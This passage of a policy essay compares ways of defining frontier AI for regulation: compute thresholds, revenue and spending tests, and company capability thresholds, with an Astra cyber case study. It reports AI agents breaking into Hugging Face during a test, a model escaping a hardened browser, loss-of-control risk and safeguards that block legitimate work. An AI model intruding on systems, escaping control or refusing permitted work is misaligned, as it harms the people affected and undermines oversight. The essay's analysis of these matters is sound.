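The criticism about hypothetical harms was prominent before the Bletchley summit. Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation, complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Making Science Public also quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wanted governments to deal with inaccurate and prejudiced AI in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. AlgoSoc (2023) called the summit "safety washing".

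Stilgoe's description of the risks is out of date in at least one area, since Epoch's Firefox result shows a measured ability to attack widely used software. Sharkey's concern about priorities doesn't depend on whether future risks are real. Officials have limited time, and testing whether the newest model can break into computers doesn't help someone rejected for a job by a faulty system.

Defenders of the term can reply that regulators needed a name for a small group of models, since "foundation model" also covers many small and harmless ones. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act and other legislation already used it, and because they wanted a narrower class of relatively advanced and novel systems. They described frontier regulation as an addition to rules on the harms of existing AI, and wanted clear exemptions for small and academic developers.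 The need for a narrower class is a good reason to have a separate name, but "most capable models" would have worked without the associations of "frontier". Changing the name would not satisfy critics who want governments to spend less time on future dangers, because the focus on those dangers comes from defining models by what they could do.

### Who gained from the term

AI companies helped to give "frontier AI" its regulatory meaning, although uses from 2018 show that OpenAI did not coin the phrase, contrary to Stilgoe's claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 24 authors, of whom four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft, but it cautions that not every author endorsed every claim. Three weeks later, four companies used "frontier" in the name of their new forum and decided who qualified to join. The UK government acknowledged that its definition built on those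 of "civil society and corporate actors".

The word "frontier" flattered the companies, since it implies to customers and investors that a product is among the most advanced in the world. The companies also became the obvious people for governments to consult. Anderljung and colleagues warned that officials who depend on companies for expertise may write rules that favour them, and that a licensing system could concentrate power in the companies that get licences. Their definition also placed the most serious danger in future models, so the rules they proposed would have applied mainly to the next generation rather than to products already on sale.

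The companies also took a risk by accepting the label, because the paper proposed compulsory registration, outside scrutiny and possibly licences for frontier developers. A company seeking only good publicity would hardly have wanted such rules. Smaller developers stood to benefit if the rules applied only to the largest companies. Researchers concerned about catastrophic risks also gained, since the British government adopted their wording almost unchanged within about two months.

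## Definitions by training compute and company size

A compute threshold attaches a legal duty to any model trained with more than a stated number of operations. Unlike a comparison with the best existing models, it doesn't change when a competitor releases a better one. The EU and three US states now use compute thresholds, and the states combine theirs with a test of the developer's revenue.

### Counting the operations

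Developers feed a language model its training text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under half of the 10²⁶ that the US states use. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones they use.

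Training compute can be roughly checked from the hardware, without access to the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 20,000 of these chips would take about 26 weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 per cent of full speed the same run would last 66 weeks. Newer chips are several times faster, but the method is the same. The number of chips, their type and the length of the run set an upper limit on the training compute.

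### What counts as training

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Developers then improved the model in post-training, by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and its total compute would have to be measured again each time.

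The 1 per cent figure soon went out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and its competitors copied the method. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report estimates that post-training now takes 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute, and that many observers expect the share to grow. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, and post-training makes up 20 per cent of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model exceeds the American threshold only if post-training counts.

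Legislators have mostly decided to count compute used beyond pretraining. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. California's law includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic data might therefore have to report a higher compute figure in Europe than in California for the same model.

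Ball and Ramakrishnan listed other cases that a definition would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the work. A future model might keep learning after its release, and then all the compute that customers use might count as training. A model above the threshold might also generate a more efficient design that lets the developer train a successor below it. They accepted that each question could be answered, but expected states to answer differently. So far New York and Illinois have copied California's wording almost exactly, although their agencies and courts may still interpret it differently.

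### The laws compared

The table shows what each legal instrument measures and what happens when a model or company meets the test. It includes a June 2026 federal order that does not use compute.

| Instrument | Test | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer tells the government about planned and current training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests | Issued October 2023; President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
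| AI Act (EU) | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The developer notifies the European Commission, evaluates the model, assesses and reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and maintains cybersecurity | In force since August 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | All: a transparency report with each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Enacted September 2025 |
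| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same two tests as California | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a statement of ownership and pay towards the cost of enforcement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same two tests as California | Much as in New York. Large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
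| Order of 2 June 2026 (US) | A classified benchmark of the model's cyber abilities | The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities". The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines these by reference to the most advanced models, not by a fixed figure. The 10²⁵ compute threshold is a proxy that shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that, as an exception, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

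To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its benchmark results. The criteria also cover the model's reach, which training compute does not measure. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

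In its July 2025 guidelines on applying these rules, the Commission treats 10²³ operations, together with the ability to generate text, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose and falls under the Act's basic duties for such models. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, so hardly any company modifying a model would reach the one-third threshold, even if it fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards.

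*California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without human supervision, or a model's escape from control. But this definition does not determine which models the law covers. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls below the law's compute threshold, so it is not a frontier model under SB 53 even if it could do all of these things.

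New York's original bill required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

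The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same pattern. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly outside audit as the main difference from the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in all three. None of the three laws kept Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models.

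The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced the finished voluntary testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document or its metrics. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether a model meets it only by asking the government, and the order says the framework should allow developers to ask.

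### The case for compute

The main argument for a compute threshold is that more training compute has usually produced a more capable model. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. As compute increases, the model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve, and its other abilities tend to improve too. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes the correlation between compute and capability as strong for a given type of model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the growing need for chips and energy made frontier development easier to monitor, because regulators could track those resources and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

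Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and that the calculation takes few resources. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without learning how the model works. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally end up with a weaker and less dangerous model.

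High thresholds also exempt small developers. When CSET considered the question, training the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists will not accidentally exceed 10²⁶ operations.

California's legislature wants a definition with these practical advantages. Every year the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 and recommend any changes. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of dangerous abilities would do worse than compute on all three.

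Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should be an initial filter that identifies models for officials to examine and developers to test. They do not claim that compute measures danger well, and they think test results should determine which precautions a developer must take. They accept that a law may impose some precautions at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly concludes that legislators use compute mainly because it lets them find potentially dangerous models easily and in advance.

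### The case against compute

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler replied that she raised real problems but misjudged what a threshold is for. If a threshold only selects models for closer examination, it does not have to track risk precisely.

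That answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, since a developer whose model is caught by mistake only has to test it and can show that it is safe. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test a model that the filter misses, and the later stages never begin. The strength of Hooker's criticism therefore depends on how easily a developer can get dangerous abilities from a small amount of training compute. There are at least four ways to do this.

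If better algorithms tripled the efficiency of training every year, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. After about 25 months, it would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. Soon after that, a model below the EU's threshold could match one that only just exceeds the American threshold today.

Tripling is a reasonable but uncertain assumption. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall, or about 3.3 halvings, would take about 27 months, with a range of 17 months to nearly four years. The estimates are for predicting text, and efficiency at designing weapons or breaking into computers could improve faster or more slowly.

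As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and California adopted the same number 23 months later, in September 2025. If efficiency tripled each year, 10²⁶ operations could by then produce a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10²⁶ in October 2023.

**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which costs far less than giving the small model the same abilities from scratch. The small model may then do most of what the large one does while staying below a compute threshold. A law could count the large model's training compute towards the small model's total, but it would then cover every model distilled from the large one. There may be thousands of these, many of them trivial.

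**Post-training.** Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. A law that counts post-training operations doesn't solve this problem, because post-training can greatly improve a model while adding few operations to the total.

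Reinforcement learning has made the problem more visible. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini, a small version of o1, almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training. If so, a law that ranked the two by compute would rank the weaker model higher. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute, so the link between compute and capability may have weakened but not disappeared.

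**Compute at run time.** A reasoning model performs better when it uses more compute to answer a question, but training thresholds don't count that compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a user could give a model below the threshold enough run-time compute to make it as powerful as models above it. Someone could also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Each model would be exempt, even if the group were more dangerous than a single large model.

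Legislators could count run-time compute as well, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that this is harder because the total would depend on how someone uses the model. The same model might be exempt when it answers a homework question and regulated when it spends a week looking for weaknesses in a bank's software. The developer could not know the total before release. Legislators could instead keep the main threshold for pretraining and add a lower one for other systems, which would cover more models that deserve attention along with many that do not.

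Extra thinking time also has limits, because a model's performance often plateaus. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual run-time compute. Officials can therefore still learn something about what a model might do from its training compute, though less than they could in 2023.

### Too many models and too few

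A fixed threshold may miss some dangerous models, and over time it covers many ordinary ones. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months, and smaller companies reach the same levels later as chips become cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number added growing each year.

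A regulator with a few dozen specialists could examine five models closely but could hardly do the same for 165. Most of the 165 would be well behind the most capable models by then. Some could still be dangerous, but reviewing them all would leave officials less time for the newest models, whose abilities they understand least.

This makes it hard to decide even whether to raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the growing number of regulated developers is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack. If hospitals and power companies fixed their security, a government could reasonably allow more capable models without oversight.

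One proposed solution is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithm. If a developer's methods are nine times as efficient as those of a reference year, 3 × 10²⁵ operations count as 2.7 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. The efficiency figure depends on methods that companies keep secret, and it may differ between tasks, so an engineer could no longer use the formula alone to determine whether a model meets the threshold.

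### Revenue and cost tests

Some laws also test for company size because a small developer may be unable to afford the lawyers, auditors and safety staff that a law requires. California, New York and Illinois apply their heaviest duties only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares an owner with it.

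The revenue test is an addition to the compute test, so a developer must meet both before the full set of duties applies.

| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| A model above 10²⁶ operations | All duties, including a safety framework | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | No duties | No duties |

Requiring both high training compute and high revenue makes the laws less over-inclusive but more under-inclusive. A company with billions in revenue has no duties if its most dangerous model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a company with little revenue has only light duties even if it has trained a much larger model.

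The revenue test could miss companies that can afford to train frontier models. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion before it had anything to sell, probably enough for a training run above 10²⁶ operations. But investments are not revenue, and an investor without control is not an affiliate, so the company could train such a model without becoming a large frontier developer. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rises from $400 million in one year to $900 million in the next does not count as large until the year after that.

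New York adds another advantage for smaller developers. The New York State Senate's text requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but it sets fines only for large frontier developers, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

A training-cost test, which New York considered first, falls between a test of the model and a test of the company. It excludes cheap models automatically, and the amount of compute needed to meet it rises as compute gets cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the price halves, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations will cost $50 million. A law with a $100 million test will no longer cover that model, but a law with only a compute test still will. Legislators added a cost test to California's SB 1047 after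 critics objected that falling prices would bring ordinary models under the law. But cheaper compute doesn't make a model less dangerous, and it allows more people to afford one.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus mainly on companies. Frontier firms, they say, change much more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

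This test counts spending, so it would cover Safe Superintelligence in any year when the company spent more than $1 billion on research, even if it had no customers. It would also cover research that has not yet produced a large model. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that legislators could count only spending on compute, or apply the law to companies that meet either of two tests.

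A strong argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret algorithm, which a foreign government then steals and uses to build powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such mistakes. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, alongside other software that makes the trading more dangerous. A rule about the properties of models above a threshold would not cover any of these. A company might also own a very capable model that is poor at biology and a weaker one that can describe how to make a pathogen. Neither may be especially dangerous alone, but an employee or an intruder could combine them.

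Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI regulation with the regulation of banks and medicines. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so officials can approve each drug separately. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank manages its money badly, which is why many of the rules apply to the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people is more like a bank's services than a drug, because its safety depends on constant monitoring for new attacks.

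Current American laws already take this approach in part. SB 53 uses a model's compute to decide whom it regulates, but it also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal governance, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and risks from the company's own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this mixture as a possible compromise. However, the framework applies only to the developer's frontier models. If a company trains one model with more than 10²⁶ operations and a more capable one with fewer, the law requires a transparency report only for the first. A purely company-based law could require the developer to assess both.

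A spending test is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts only research whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model that can perform many intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This relies on the same comparison with humans that makes AGI and superintelligence difficult to define. A company spending close to $1 billion could argue that some of its projects have a narrower aim. It might also divide its research between subsidiaries, since the sample wording lacks California's rule about affiliates, although legislators could easily add one. These problems would not matter for a company that spends $10 billion a year on general-purpose models.

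### Small firms with dangerous models

The main weakness of a company-based law is that a small firm can build or acquire a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that the state may then need more legislation.

Falling costs make this more likely each year. If efficiency triples annually and the price of compute stays the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $111 million in two years. A firm could then match today's most expensive models while spending about a ninth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Distillation might reduce the cost much further, and a firm that starts with a free open-weight model doesn't have to pay for pretraining.

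Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, has raised about $2 billion in total and may well spend less than $1 billion on research in a given year. A law that covered only the largest American spenders would give officials no information about GLM-5.3, even though the model can attack Firefox.

Supporters of company-based regulation can answer that officials would learn of new dangers from tests of the richest firms' models about half a year before open-weight models catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan think gathering this kind of evidence may be the main purpose of frontier regulation for now. They also warn that a law with a low threshold would spread the few qualified officials across many companies.

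This is a good reason to start with large companies, provided the government can act within those months on what it learns. The reason is weaker for harms that nobody can repair in time. A defence against a new pathogen may take years to develop, and a small firm could release a model that helps people make the pathogen long before the defence is ready.

Legislators could reduce the gap by covering any developer that meets either a spending test or a compute test, instead of requiring both as the three states do for their heaviest duties. That would include a secretive laboratory with no revenue and an unusually efficient company that trained a very large model for less than $1 billion. It would still miss a firm of 20 people that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars. Identifying that firm would require testing what its model can do.

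## Definitions by tested capability

A capability threshold triggers a duty when a model can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of the developer's size or the compute used to train the model. Companies wrote most of the thresholds in use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds first among the features that twelve companies' policies share. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws still use compute and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and those developers then write their own capability thresholds.

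### From a harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one procedure for applying a threshold. The table follows it for biological weapons.

| Step | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name a harm | Terrorists attack with a known biological agent | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, approves the account of how the harm could happen |
| Describe the ability that would enable it | Meaningful help for novices who want to make such a weapon | The same group |
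| Choose tests that stand in for the ability | Questions on five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent | OpenAI's testing staff |
| Draw out the model's best performance | A version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings, with the best supporting software | OpenAI's testing staff |
| Compare with a cut-off | The score against an "indicative threshold" that staff set beforehand | Staff report the result to the group |
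| Decide | The model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more tests | The group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees |

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, so the state's law can cover a danger that is too small for OpenAI's framework. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if the capability behind it is measurable. It lists nuclear weapons as a subject for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It dropped persuasion from the framework because it believes persuasion does not meet the criteria.

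A capability threshold needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were instead the best tools on sale today, each new model might add only a little to the one before, and these small gains could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline makes it possible to measure the total gain, and a competitor's release can't change the result.

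Testers try to elicit a model's full capabilities because an attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats their result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. A high score is therefore enough to show that the model has the ability, but a model with a low score may have it too if the testers failed to elicit it.

If a model scores below the cut-off, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. If the model scores above it, the group can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, and then relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An engineer can check the score as easily as a compute figure, but the group's decision follows a standard, with the uncertainty that standards bring.

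Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to pre-approve. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the current version, in force since 8 July 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

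### The thresholds in use

OpenAI has two capability levels. It describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. The table condenses the wording for each category. A zero-day exploit is an attack method that uses a software flaw unknown to the software's makers.

| Category | High | Critical |
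|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment, produces a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
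| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

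Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing such weapons now requires. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists.

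Helping a specialist is easier than replacing one, so a model that enabled an expert to design a new pathogen, but could not do the expert's part for anyone else, would meet OpenAI's Critical level but not CB-2. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) relies on a similar distinction. It reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that the model has not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold two weeks earlier, saying that the change was meant to track the danger better. The March 2025 wording covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which seems closer to what Mythos 5 can do.

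Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development has two alternative conditions. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all, then doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's test of speed requires a fivefold acceleration, so if automation tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's second condition but not OpenAI's test.

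In July Anthropic also settled that a model has not crossed the threshold under the second condition if AI greatly speeds up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down enough to keep overall progress constant. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. But the same model could then be over or under the threshold depending on the supply of chips. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

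Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) says it narrowed these levels to the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the new levels but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

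The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too, and they can depend on competitors even where the threshold describes only the model. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented the strictest precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It will delay a model that crosses the research threshold if, for example, it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions.

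### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU combines a compute threshold with capability thresholds. Developers whose models exceed the AI Act's compute threshold can follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the resulting duties. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with such models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs describe the Code as voluntary, though the duties in the Act are mandatory.

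*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped. A company that signs the Code cannot leave out one of these risks merely because its own framework does.

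The Code lets each company decide where to set the threshold. CSET explains that developers must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance. They choose how much risk is acceptable, but they can't adjust that tolerance as a release date approaches, and they should release a model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, reach opposite decisions about release and both comply.

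In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets the Code and California's law, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own decisions. The new framework describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out. A model could do that without finding any zero-day flaws by itself, so it could pose a systemic risk in Europe while remaining well below OpenAI's Critical level.

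### Astra and the Critical cyber level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

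Eleven days later, Astra's level was still undecided. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that much of the affected work remained paused while engineers moved it to safer systems. Monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but this followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. That two-week pause therefore cannot be clearly attributed to the threshold.

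On 1 September OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level, based on evidence described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws that nobody had planted. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it, starting from an ordinary user's account.

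This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not exactly match the threshold. The first Critical condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and exploits of "all severity levels", while the published examples concern a browser and an operating system. OpenAI used its judgement and chose the more cautious reading, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have read the same words more strictly.

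OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September despite the label, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection check requests that Astra does not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

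In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. The framework's instruction to halt development until Critical safeguards exist is also hard to apply, because OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new controls and continued the rest. That complies only if those controls count as the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had complained that the sections on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance".

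### What "cannot rule out" does to a definition

OpenAI's threshold describes a model that can do certain things. For three and a half weeks, OpenAI applied stricter controls to a model because it could not rule out that the model could do them. This reverses the burden of proof and, in effect, lowers the threshold.

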